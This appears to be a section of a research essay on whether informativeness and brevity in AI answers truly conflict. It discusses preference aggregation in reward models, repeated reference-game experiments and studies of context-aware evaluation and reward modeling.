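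Suppose a question has a long answer and a short one. For 60% of listeners, the long answer is worth 0.8 and the short one 0.7. For the other 40%, the long answer is worth 0.1 and the short one 0.9. Each rater has one of these listeners in mind and always picks the better answer for that listener. The long answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, even though its average worth is only 0.52, compared with 0.78 for the short answer.

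Giving each listener the better answer would yield 0.84. The long answer falls short of that by 0.32, and 0.26 of the shortfall comes from recording which answer won but not by how much. A developer could recover that part by collecting good numerical ratings. Only the remaining 0.06 comes from giving everyone the same answer, which caused the whole loss for the experts and novices. The Borda result therefore supports the artifact view less than it may seem to, because a developer could fix much of the loss it describes without learning anything about individual users.

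The same mechanism can favour brevity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose advice on how to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. In the two-answer case, for example, if the majority preferred the long answer by 0.8 and the minority preferred the short one by 0.1, the raters would make the same choices as before, but the long answer would be better on average. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility when hidden context shifts the worth of each answer by independent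 random amounts drawn from the same distribution. Expertise doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the worth of short answers and lowers the worth of long ones.

### What hesitant raters reveal

Real raters waver between answers they find nearly equal, and how much they waver gives some information about how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by having each rater choose at random according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how decisive the raters are. At β = 5, raters from the 60% majority would pick the long answer only 62% of the time, and raters from the minority would pick it about 2% of the time. The long answer would then win 38% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score the short one higher. For the long answer to win, raters from the majority would have to pick it more than five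 times in six, despite the small difference between the answers for them.

Hesitation also affects the result for experts and novices. If raters always pick the better answer for their listener, the three answers tie, because experts and novices rank them in opposite orders. When raters hesitate (β = 5), the middling answer beats the short one 55% of the time and the long one 54% of the time.

Hesitation doesn't solve the problem in general. Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They calculate that with utilities between 0 and 1, β = 5 and many possible answers, no method that gets one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility a single policy could achieve. Borda count guarantees at least 16%, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can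 make the result much worse. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks assistants by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that standard reward estimation gives less weight to users who strongly favour one of two outputs. A rater who already picks the short answer 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if her preference becomes twice as strong.

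A medium-length answer can win most comparisons even when readers value it least on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has an average value of 1, compared with 1.33 for each of the others. But it wins about 50.3% of comparisons against either, so training on unlimited comparisons favours it.

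The outcome also depends on which answers the raters see. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two answers, however much data there is.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training objective may be part of why some assistants feel like "the safe average". This plausibly explains middling length, but Borda count doesn't always favour the middle. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which Borda count fails to select the way of answering with the highest total utility, which is never the best for any single query.

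### Do preferences reverse between listeners?

The artifact view can be right only if listeners disagree about which answer is better. If all listeners ranked the answers in the same order, both the average and the Borda count would preserve that order, so scoring without a listener could not cause the conflict.

Research on teaching gives good evidence that preferences, or at least needs, reverse depending on what people already know. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge learned more from low-support teaching, by about 0.4. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. *Rethinking pre-training* attributes it to redundancy,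 since detailed explanations that novices need can distract or overload people who already know the material.

*Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* summarises studies of text in which readers with little knowledge understood a more elaborated version better, while knowledgeable readers understood a less elaborated one better. The extra elaboration took up the knowledgeable readers' time and also reduced their understanding, and more information could never reduce the understanding of the ideal reader in Blackwell's theorem. This makes the experts' low score for the long answer more believable. However, "support" in the meta-analysis means much more than extra words, and a student learning a subject has a different aim from a cook who wants a boiling time.

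Raters of AI answers also disagree about length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' judgements in two datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then classified the causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
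|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Complexity, including the expertise an answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

This shows that averaging hides real disagreement about length, but differences in knowledge or purpose may explain only part of that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues class verbosity as response style, where they think individual taste matters more than content. Two people with the same knowledge and purpose may disagree about length because one has less time to read. This conflict between listeners arises because each of them also has to weigh informativeness against brevity.

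A small simulation illustrates the damage pooling can do. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, created 60 artificial raters in three equal groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One reward model trained on everyone agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time, worse than chance. Separate models for groups inferred from the data agreed 67.9% of the time. But the simulated raters had fixed preferences for certain styles and word counts, so the experiment assumes that preferences reverse between groups and doesn't test whether they do.

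The second premise, that context-free scores average over purposes, also needs some qualification. Wang and colleagues had annotators judge length against what the prompt calls for, so the averaging covers only the people who might send that prompt. "How long should I simmer soaked kidney beans?" probably comes mostly from people who know about soaking, so there is less to average over than with "How do I cook dried kidney beans?"

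### Does each listener have one best answer?

The other condition is that each listener has one clearly best answer. The table of experts and novices seems to meet it because its numbers already combine the benefit of an answer with the effort of reading it. Almost any listener has an answer with the highest total, even a listener who faces a hard trade-off, like the novice whose best answer about beans changed with the weight on length. The trade-off disappears for a listener only if one answer is both the most informative and the shortest.

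Taken strictly, the artifact view's two conditions contradict each other if brevity means having fewer words. Preferences can't reverse between experts and novices if no listener ever gives up brevity for information. Novices could have the short answer that experts prefer. If the long answer is better for novices, it must be more informative to them, because it isn't shorter, so they are giving up brevity to get information.

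One way to resolve the conflict is to count all the effort the listener needs to reach her goal. "Soak, then cook as usual" is five words, but a novice who has to look up the rest will spend more time than if she had read a full paragraph. For her, the long answer is both more informative and less work. This fits relevance theory, which measures effort for a particular individual. But counting effort this way doesn't resolve the conflict for sentences that tell her something useful she would never have looked up. A warning about slow cookers makes a novice safer, but if she didn't know there was a danger, it saves her no searching and adds reading time.

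The other solution is to weaken the condition, so that an answer is "clearly best" if it stays best under any reasonable penalty for length. Suppose the novices' 0.9 for the long answer is a 0.98 chance of success minus 0.08 for the reading, and their 0.7 for the middling answer is 0.74 minus 0.04. The long answer then remains better than the middling one until the penalty for reading is six times as large. Novices still face a trade-off, but a developer could safely ignore it.

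This weaker claim is the most defensible version of the artifact view. It concerns the size of the differences, so it can be true for some prompts and false for others. The experts' numbers make it somewhat less plausible. If a novice loses 0.08 by reading the long answer, an expert should lose 0.6 only if he is in a great hurry, or if the extra text makes him miss or misunderstand what he needs.

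### When averaging hides a conflict

Blind scoring can also hide a real conflict. Suppose a long answer raises novices' chance of success from 60% to 90%, but makes the one number experts want harder to find and lowers their chance from 95% to 65%. With equal numbers of novices and experts, readers succeed 77.5% of the time with either answer. The short answer looks just as informative as the long one and is quicker to read, so a developer would see no conflict between informativeness and brevity. But novices do face a conflict, because the long answer takes more time to read and raises their chance of success by 30 percentage points.

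The near-zero correlation between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 could hide a pattern like this. To find out, researchers would have to compare the best answers at each length for the same listener.

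## How people's speech changes when they know their listener

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which the same two people talk about the same things repeatedly, counting the words and mistakes as the pair's shared history builds up. If informativeness and brevity conflict only because the speaker doesn't know the listener, these pairs should get briefer without getting harder to understand.

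### The tangram game

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) ran the classic version with eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on either side of an opaque screen with the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram figure, a black silhouette made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put the second set in the same order by talking with the director, and they could talk for as long as they liked. Each pair played six rounds, with both sets in a new order each time. After each round, the students learned which cards were out of place.

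One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round he called it "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop right after the first round. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Over the whole game, pairs put only 2% of the cards in the wrong place.

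Pairs could keep talking until both partners were satisfied, so accuracy stayed high. The number of words they needed to reach that accuracy fell by four fifths. They made so few errors that accuracy had almost no room to improve.

Accuracy had more room to improve in an online version of the game. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs who typed to each other. In each of six rounds, the director described the 12 figures one at a time, and the matcher clicked on the one she thought he meant. Both then saw whether she was right. Descriptions again became much shorter. In the first round, matchers picked the wrong figure 23% of the time if they had stayed silent and 20% if they had sent a message. By the last round, most pairs made almost no mistakes. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) cites Zhao and Conwell's analysis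 of the same games, which puts accuracy at 78% in the first round and 96% in the sixth. These figures probably overstate accuracy slightly, because Hawkins, Frank and Goodman excluded eight pairs who did badly in most rounds and seemed to be guessing or rushing.

The result also holds for objects other than tangrams. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 32 pairs of people matched pictures of 12 baskets, which have no obvious names, over four rounds. With each round, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points and the conversation got about 75 words shorter, or roughly six fewer words per basket.

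In these games, then, people get briefer and clearer at the same time.

### Fatigue, practice or shared history

People might also use fewer words because they are tired, or because they have got better at the game in general. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 pairs in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*. Each pair played five rounds with a set of ten figures. Five figures came up in every round, and the other five were controls, with a different one in each round. If people were just tired or well practised, they should have been brief about the control figure in the fifth round too.

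Accuracy, length and speed all improved more for the repeated figures than for the control figures. Judging by the regression coefficients, the trend for control figures was about a sixth as steep in accuracy and about a fifth as steep in length. Fatigue and general practice therefore explain only a small part of the change.

This comparison still leaves two explanations for the rest. By the fifth round, the speaker has practiced naming that particular figure, and the listener has also learned the name. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, separated the two by changing the listener. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six more with another, using the same figures. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four ways, with eight three-person groups for each.

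| What the second matcher did during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director as a silent participant | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened from the next room by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Sat in the room and listened, but couldn't see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |

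A director facing a complete newcomer already had a good short name for every figure, but used almost four times as many words as in the round before. Practice helped a little. In the newcomer condition, the first round took 304 seconds with the first matcher and 196 with the second. By the sixth round, the second matcher's time had fallen to 40 seconds. The error rate was 2.3% and didn't differ significantly between conditions, so directors used the extra words to keep the newcomer as accurate as their previous partner.

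The matchers who watched by video had seen the figures and heard every word, just as the silent participants had, and the directors knew this. Directors still took longer with the video watchers, averaging 128 seconds for the first round compared with 70 for the silent participants. They also used more words, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers can't be sure a bystander has paid attention and taken in the right information. Speakers can be brief when they share common ground with a listener, which requires each person to know what the other knows, so it isn't enough for the listener to have the information.

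### How speakers decide what to cut

Directors follow patterns when they shorten their descriptions. In the 83 online games, Hawkins and colleagues found that words from the same phrase tended to disappear together. Between the first round and the last, directors cut 91% of their determiners, such as "the" and "a", but only 59% of their nouns. They were also more likely to keep a word they had first used for just one figure than a word they had used for several. One description of a person with raised arms "like a choir singer" became "choir singer", perhaps because many tangram figures seem to have arms, so mentioning them would do less to distinguish this one.

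Directors also shortened their description of a figure less after the matcher had picked the wrong one than after a correct choice. The difference was 0.28 on a logarithmic scale, which would make the description about a quarter shorter after a success than after an error. An error on one figure didn't make directors wordier about the next, so they were responding to evidence of how the matcher had understood that particular description rather than becoming more cautious in general.

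*Convention-formation in iterated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2017), an earlier paper by the same team, explains the shortening with a version of the RSA model in which neither player knows at first how the other will apply a word. The listener might, for example, take "the dancer" to mean this figure or the one with the bent leg. To avoid being misunderstood, the speaker gives several partly redundant descriptions. Each successful exchange teaches both players something about the other's usage, so shorter messages become more reliable and the extra descriptions add less and less. The model therefore doesn't need to assume that speakers become lazier. In simulations of a simplified game, accuracy rose over the rounds and, when the speaker could combine words, messages also got shorter.

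An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the trade-off. Suppose that in the first round a two-word label leads the matcher to the right figure 50% of the time, while an 18-word description does so 90% of the time. If utility is ln P − k × length, as in the bean example, the description is better if the penalty k is below about 0.037 per word. By the sixth round, the label works 97% of the time and the description 98%, so the description is better only if k is below about 0.0006.

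The longer description is still slightly more informative in the sixth round, so a small conflict remains for one listener. But its 16 extra words now add only one percentage point, and hardly anyone would want them, as the weaker version of the artifact view predicts.

### Words that only look redundant

People often add details that the listener doesn't need, which seems to break Grice's rule against saying too much. Degen and colleagues cite Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) among those who have concluded from this that speakers are not economical, and also as evidence that speakers avoid saying too little. If both findings are right, speakers tend to over-describe, which is sensible if being misunderstood is worse than using an unnecessary adjective.

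Degen and colleagues, by contrast, think such words are often useful. If there is a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, "the small pin" is enough to identify the third, but speakers routinely say "the small blue pin". They are much less likely to say "the big red pin" when "the red pin" would do. A speaker who just liked long descriptions would add size as readily as colour.

In their continuous-meaning model, a word is not simply true or false of an object, as in the basic RSA model, but fits it to some degree between 0 and 1. In their example, a size word has a fit of 0.8 with objects it describes and 0.2 with the others. Colour words are more clear-cut, with a fit of 0.99 or 0.01. The fit of a two-adjective phrase is the product of the two fits, and the listener divides belief among the objects in proportion to fit:

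| Phrase | Big blue pin | Big red pin | Small blue pin | Listener's belief in the small blue pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 |
| "small blue" | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.792 | 0.792 / 0.992 = 0.80 |

"Small" leaves some doubt because people differ over what counts as small. Adding "blue" removes part of that doubt by practically eliminating the red pin. For the red pin, a second adjective adds little. In the model, "red" alone brings the listener's belief that this pin is meant to 0.98, and adding "big" raises it only to 0.99.

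These figures follow the formula as Degen and colleagues state it. Their table instead shows a rise from 0.48 to 0.50 for "small blue" and a fall from 0.57 to 0.52 for "big red", the values that result from exponentiating each fit before dividing. The size of the benefit therefore depends considerably on how it is calculated, but an extra colour word helps more than an extra size word with either method.

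In the first experiment, pairs of people played an online game in which the speaker typed a description and the listener clicked on an object. Each critical set had three to five objects of the same kind, such as pins, and either size or colour was enough to identify the target. Across 2,076 descriptions, speakers added an unnecessary colour far more often than an unnecessary size. They also added these unnecessary words more often when the words ruled out more of the other objects.

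The fitted model closely matched the proportions of each type of description, with a correlation of 0.99 across conditions and 0.85 when broken down by item. Degen and colleagues fitted its five parameters to the same data, so this shows that the model can reproduce the pattern, not that it predicted the numbers in advance.

The fitted costs of mentioning size and colour were both close to zero, and Degen and colleagues conclude that their data don't justify including any cost. As with the game of three faces, then, the model's good fit isn't evidence of a real conflict. But typing one more adjective takes very little effort, which may be undetectable until it adds up over a long description. If extra words took no effort, it would be hard to explain why directors in the tangram game went from 41 words to 8.

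The continuous-meaning account also makes it harder to tell from the text alone which words are unnecessary. Degen and colleagues report that people with only one banana in front of them never call it "the yellow banana" but almost always say "the blue banana" if it is blue. Neither colour word is strictly needed, since there is only one banana. In the model, "blue" still helps because "banana" alone is a poor fit for a blue one. A scorer who marked down every detail that wasn't logically required would penalize "blue" even though it helps the listener.

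### What happens within a single round

Improvement from round to round doesn't show whether a shorter description in any given round would have been less clear. In the first round, the director already knows who the partner is and what the task is, but the partner still seems to need about 40 words.

A comparison between studies suggests that the trade-off in the first round is real. In the 2017 sample of Hawkins and colleagues, directors who typed used about 20 words per figure in the first round, half as many as the students who spoke aloud in 1986. In the later online games, directors probably used even fewer words because they no longer had to give each figure's position, and matchers got more than a fifth of the first-round figures wrong. The overall error rate in 1986 was 2%, or about 12 mistakes in 576 placements. Even if the students had made all of those mistakes in the first round,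 the error rate for that round would have been only 12%.

The briefer descriptions came with more mistakes, but this is weak evidence because the groups differed in much besides length. The students talked with a screen between them and could rearrange their cards until they were satisfied, while the online matchers were paid strangers who had one click per figure. A better test would randomly assign directors different word limits in the first round and count the errors.

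The 1986 game gives cleaner evidence of how much a good description's length depends on the listener's situation. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive figure, partly because the matcher had fewer cards left to choose from. By the sixth round, the decline was only 0.4 words per figure. If length depended only on how many cards were left, it should have fallen as steeply in the sixth round as in the first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that by then the pairs had agreed on names that worked almost regardless of which other cards were left.

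### From naming a figure to explaining something

Success at picking one figure out of 12 is unusually easy to check. There is one right answer, both players find out at once whether they reached it, and the director can adjust his next description. An explanation has no such test. The novice with the kidney beans may say she understands and then switch on the slow cooker anyway, and she will probably never tell the assistant.

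People normally stop talking once they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Zeng and colleagues point out that this standard ranges from perfect accuracy in air-traffic control to polite engagement in a checkout line. In the tangram game, the experimenters set the standard. But someone who asks an assistant how inflation works may not know how well she wants to understand it until she has read part of the answer.

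Unlike most conversations with assistants, the game also requires the director to convey the same 12 things six times. The 8 words he uses in the last round are enough only because he used 41 in the first. Common ground lets people use fewer words to refer back to what they both already know, but not to convey a fact that is new to the listener. An assistant that has talked to the novice for months may be able to skip the part about soaking, but it still needs a sentence to tell her about the toxin.

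Open conversation also differs from the tangram game in what speakers can do with the words they save. In the game, there is nothing more to say once the matcher has the right figure, whereas in an open conversation, a speaker who can be brief about the background may use the space to go further into the subject. As common ground grows, answers might then become more informative while staying the same length. A study that only counted words would miss this improvement in the trade-off.

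The games show more clearly why short answers are hard to judge from outside. In the 83 online games, different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, such as "ghost" and "angel", and the names grew less alike across pairs as the rounds went on. Zeng and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which matchers did better than people who overheard the conversation, because overhearers couldn't ask questions or show that they were lost. Someone who hadn't even heard the earlier rounds would have good reason to rate the long first description above "the ice skater", although the matcher no longer needed the longer version.

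## Whether reward models and raters take the listener into account

Most raters of AI answers have to guess who asked the question and why. If knowing who asked wouldn't change their ratings, then leaving out the listener can't be why informativeness and brevity seem to conflict.

### Telling raters who is asking

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this on models that are no longer current. They had three language models judge 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, and all three agreed that 1,881 needed more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. Queries had about nine questions on average, and picking one answer to each gave a profile of a possible user. People who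 checked a sample of 154 queries judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the answering models nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it, and in the third, both did. For each pair of models in each setting, three people rated the answers to 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Panels of five language models also rated the answers.

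Raters agreed more when they saw the context. Among human raters, the share who sided with the majority was 66–71% in the standard setting, 71–75% when only the raters saw the context, and 74–76% when the answering models saw it too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant, partly because 100 queries is a small sample. Among model raters, the share rose from 64–73% to 75–81% when only the raters saw the context, and every increase was significant.

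These percentages are less impressive than they sound because random choices also produce high agreement. When three people pick at random between two answers, 75% of them side with the majority on average, because at least two must agree. If they also choose "tie" a third of the time, the figure is 63%. Without context, human agreement was no better than guessing could produce, and context raised it only to about the top of that 63–75% range. Agreement with context reached 77–83% when one answer met more of the user's requirements than the other, so context helped most when it gave raters something definite to check.

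The next table shows the first model's lead over the second in each pair, in percentage points of queries won. A minus sign means the first model trailed.

| Pair and raters | No context | Only raters see context | Both see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash, models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B, people | +21 | +9 | +31 |
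| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B, models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large, people | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large, models | +16 | −6 | +28 |

The middle column matters most for the artifact view because its answers are the same as in the standard setting and only the raters' knowledge differs. With human raters, the same model won each pair as before, but with model raters, two rankings reversed and a near-tie became a clear lead. Human rankings reversed for two pairs when the answering models also saw the context, but the raters were then judging different answers. Those reversals show which model adapts better to a described user, not that raters had misjudged the original answers.

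Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model raters react more strongly because they check each stated requirement, which turns small differences into wins. With context, model raters declared ties on fewer than 1% of queries, while human raters declared more ties than they had without context for two of the three pairs. The human raters may better represent a user who would be happy with either answer.

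Context also made raters 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choices by surface features such as style. This drop is hard to interpret because people who saw the context first had to check each answer against every follow-up question, which would draw anyone's attention to content. The classification also counted "conciseness" and "length" as surface features but "completeness" and "level of detail" as content. A rater who wrote "more detail than this user wants" instead of "too long" would therefore be counted as citing content, even if her opinion of the answer was the same.

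Some of the follow-up questions asked how long or how detailed the answer should be. A rater who learns that the user wants a short summary no longer has to weigh length against completeness, but only because the user has already done so. This kind of context therefore doesn't support the artifact view, which needs context that removes the trade-off.

Answers written without context also tend to suit a particular kind of listener. Malaviya and colleagues had a model rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different users, and the ratings were higher for people with a basic grasp of the topic than for experts. When GPT-4o received a description of the user, it still served some users better than others, with especially large gaps for requests about length and level of detail.

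### When the readers do the rating

Image descriptions allow a cleaner test, because the blind and low-vision people who rely on them can rate them. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles and asked people to describe it there. One photograph shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A careful description of the gazebo's shape and roof works well in the article on gazebos but doesn't help in the article on sculpture.

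Sixteen blind or low-vision participants then rated 68 of the descriptions, each in its article. How easily they could imagine the image predicted their overall ratings about as well as the details' relevance to the article did. Kreiss and colleagues also examined two automatic metrics, neither of which takes the article as an input. CLIPScore measures how well a description fits an image, and SPURTS uses only the description's text. Neither can give the gazebo description a high score in one article and a low score in another, even if it deserves both. When Kreiss and colleagues adapted CLIPScore to include the article, its scores matched human ratings better. The problem has persisted beyond those metrics. *CANVAS* (2026) cites a study by An and colleagues in which automatic metrics only weakly captured which model-written descriptions blind and low-vision people preferred.

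This is good evidence that context-free scores can miss what listeners value. But the listeners in this study, who were blind or had low vision, tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants' ratings had no correlation with length. Guidelines for image descriptions often recommend keeping them short, and Kreiss and colleagues suspect that this advice is connected to what sighted people think. The two groups' ratings correlated on every question, so raters who stand in for listeners can share much of their judgement and still be wrong about length. Longer descriptions take longer to hear through a screen reader, so the blind and low-vision participants may have been giving up time to get information. The link between length and their ratings is only a correlation, though, and may arise because more careful writers write more.

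Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated length from content in *When More Words Say Less*. For each of 5,000 images, a model wrote one description that padded a human caption without adding facts and another that combined the facts from five captions. When the two were equally long, people preferred the one with more facts. To measure how specific each description was, Kapur and colleagues used CLIPScore to rank all 5,000 images by how well they matched it. On average, the right image ranked 12th for the fact-filled descriptions and 34th for the padded ones.

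They also asked GPT-4o-mini to describe the images under different instructions. Telling it to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and slightly more specific. Limiting it to 200 characters produced less specific descriptions than asking for concision did, even at the same length. The model's usual descriptions were therefore not on the trade-off frontier, since a better instruction improved both brevity and specificity without any information about the reader.

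However, specificity in this sense is context-free, because it depends on how an image differs from thousands of unrelated ones. The gazebo description could score very well and still be useless beside an article on sculpture.

### Misjudging the listener or misjudging the answer

A reward model can go wrong because it has the wrong listener in mind, or because it misjudges what the right listener would want. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, derived a bound that separates these errors. Let Δ be the true difference in worth between two answers, averaged over everyone who might send the prompt, and let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate. For each context z, such as a kind of user, p(z) is its true probability given the prompt, and p̂(z) is the probability that the reward model in effect assigns to it. Then

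|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ (sum over z of p(z) × |Δ_z − Δ̂_z|) + (sum over z of |Δ̂_z| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|)

The first sum is the error in judging answers once the kind of user is known, and the second is the error from expecting the wrong mix of users.

Suppose the long answer about kidney beans is worth 0.5 more than the short one to novices and 0.5 less to experienced cooks, and the reward model has both values right. If 60% of the people asking are novices, the long answer is better by 0.1 on average. But if the reward model behaves as though only 30% are novices, it scores the short answer 0.2 higher. The whole error of 0.3 comes from using the wrong share of novices.

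If the reward model knows who is asking, the second sum is zero. If it has to guess, describing users in more detail makes guessing harder. In Pitis and colleagues' extreme case, the context states which answer is preferred, so judging the answers is trivial but inferring the context is as hard as writing the answer. The bound also does not show whether informativeness and brevity conflict for a single listener, because Δ_z already includes the effort of reading.

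Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples to test whether reward models use context when they have it. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, and each context favours a different answer. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer full of nutritional facts is better for a student in a nutrition class, and an answer about the food industry is better for a student in a business competition. A reward model that ignores the context can get only half of these choices right. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample.

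The context was either a criterion, which states what a good answer should do, or a scenario, which describes the user's situation. The table shows the share of correct choices when context was given, including results on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 87% | 75% | 68% |
| The same model after fine-tuning on reversals | 98.5% | 96% | 79% |
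| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, models did worse with scenarios than with criteria. Scenarios are closer to what an assistant might know about a real user, since the model has to work out what the user needs. Fine-tuning helped a lot on new examples from the same source, but less on the other researchers' data.

Even blunt instructions barely changed some models' choices. Pitis and colleagues added a context that asked for bad answers and told the model to rate poor ones higher. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still chose the normally preferred answer 87% of the time, compared with 88% without the instruction. The Mistral reward model did so 51% of the time before fine-tuning and 29% after. These results are from 2024, and current models probably follow such instructions better. Still, the results show that including information about the listener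 in a reward model's input doesn't guarantee that it will affect the scores.

Adding a guessed context only slightly improved predictions of real human choices. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 wrote a plausible context after seeing the prompt and both answers. This context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which answer the person chose, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice to the model.

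The pizza example reverses which content the reader wants but not how much, so success on cases like it doesn't show that a reward model can detect when a reader needs fewer words.

### Reward models that hardly use the prompt

If a reward model's scores depend little on the prompt, listener context in the prompt will have little effect on them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. Preference datasets seldom contain the same two answers under different prompts, so a reward model can learn to score preferred answers above rejected ones without learning how the prompt affects the choice. Mao and colleagues took a reward model that did well on standard tests and used it to rescore answers from its training data under randomly chosen prompts. The score gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed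 centred on their original values.

They therefore split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-related reward(x, y) + prompt-free reward(y)

The prompt-free part depends only on the answer. For a pair of answers, the difference between their prompt-free rewards is the number d that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(gap under x − d) = 1/2

where σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced these answers. After subtracting d, the reward model has no overall preference between the answers until it knows the prompt.

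For example, suppose a long answer outscores a short one by 3 points under one of two equally likely prompts and by 1 point under the other. Then d is 2, and subtracting it leaves gaps of +1 and −1. The long answer wins under both prompts, but under the second it wins only because of an advantage it has regardless of the prompt.

In a toy experiment, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which raters had preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the reward model quickly began to score longer answers higher regardless of the prompt. When the researchers postponed training on pairs whose scores differed widely even with the prompt ignored, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

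In another toy experiment, Mao and colleagues made the prompt state what the user wanted. They copied half of the examples, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response to the copies, and reversed the preference to match. Ordinary training still produced a preference that was mostly independent of the prompt, and accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, down from 52.0% with the original data alone. Their method raised accuracy to 51.6%. However, RewardBench doesn't test whether the improved model would favour short answers for users who ask for them.

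Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make rewards depend more on the prompt by checking how well it can be recovered from the answer. They gathered four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from any one answer. The prediction error, s, should be small when the answer reflects what the prompt was about. They then trained a reward model to maximise the probability

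σ[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k × (s_chosen − s_rejected)]

which makes the fitted reward equal to the ordinary reward minus k × s.

In 87.7% of comparisons, the decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. With this signal, a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Given a lengthened and a shortened version of the same answer, the ordinary reward model favoured one over the other by about three to one, while the new model chose each almost equally often. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly because, Lu and colleagues explain, a proper refusal can look off-topic. They also warn that an answer can be on topic but false.

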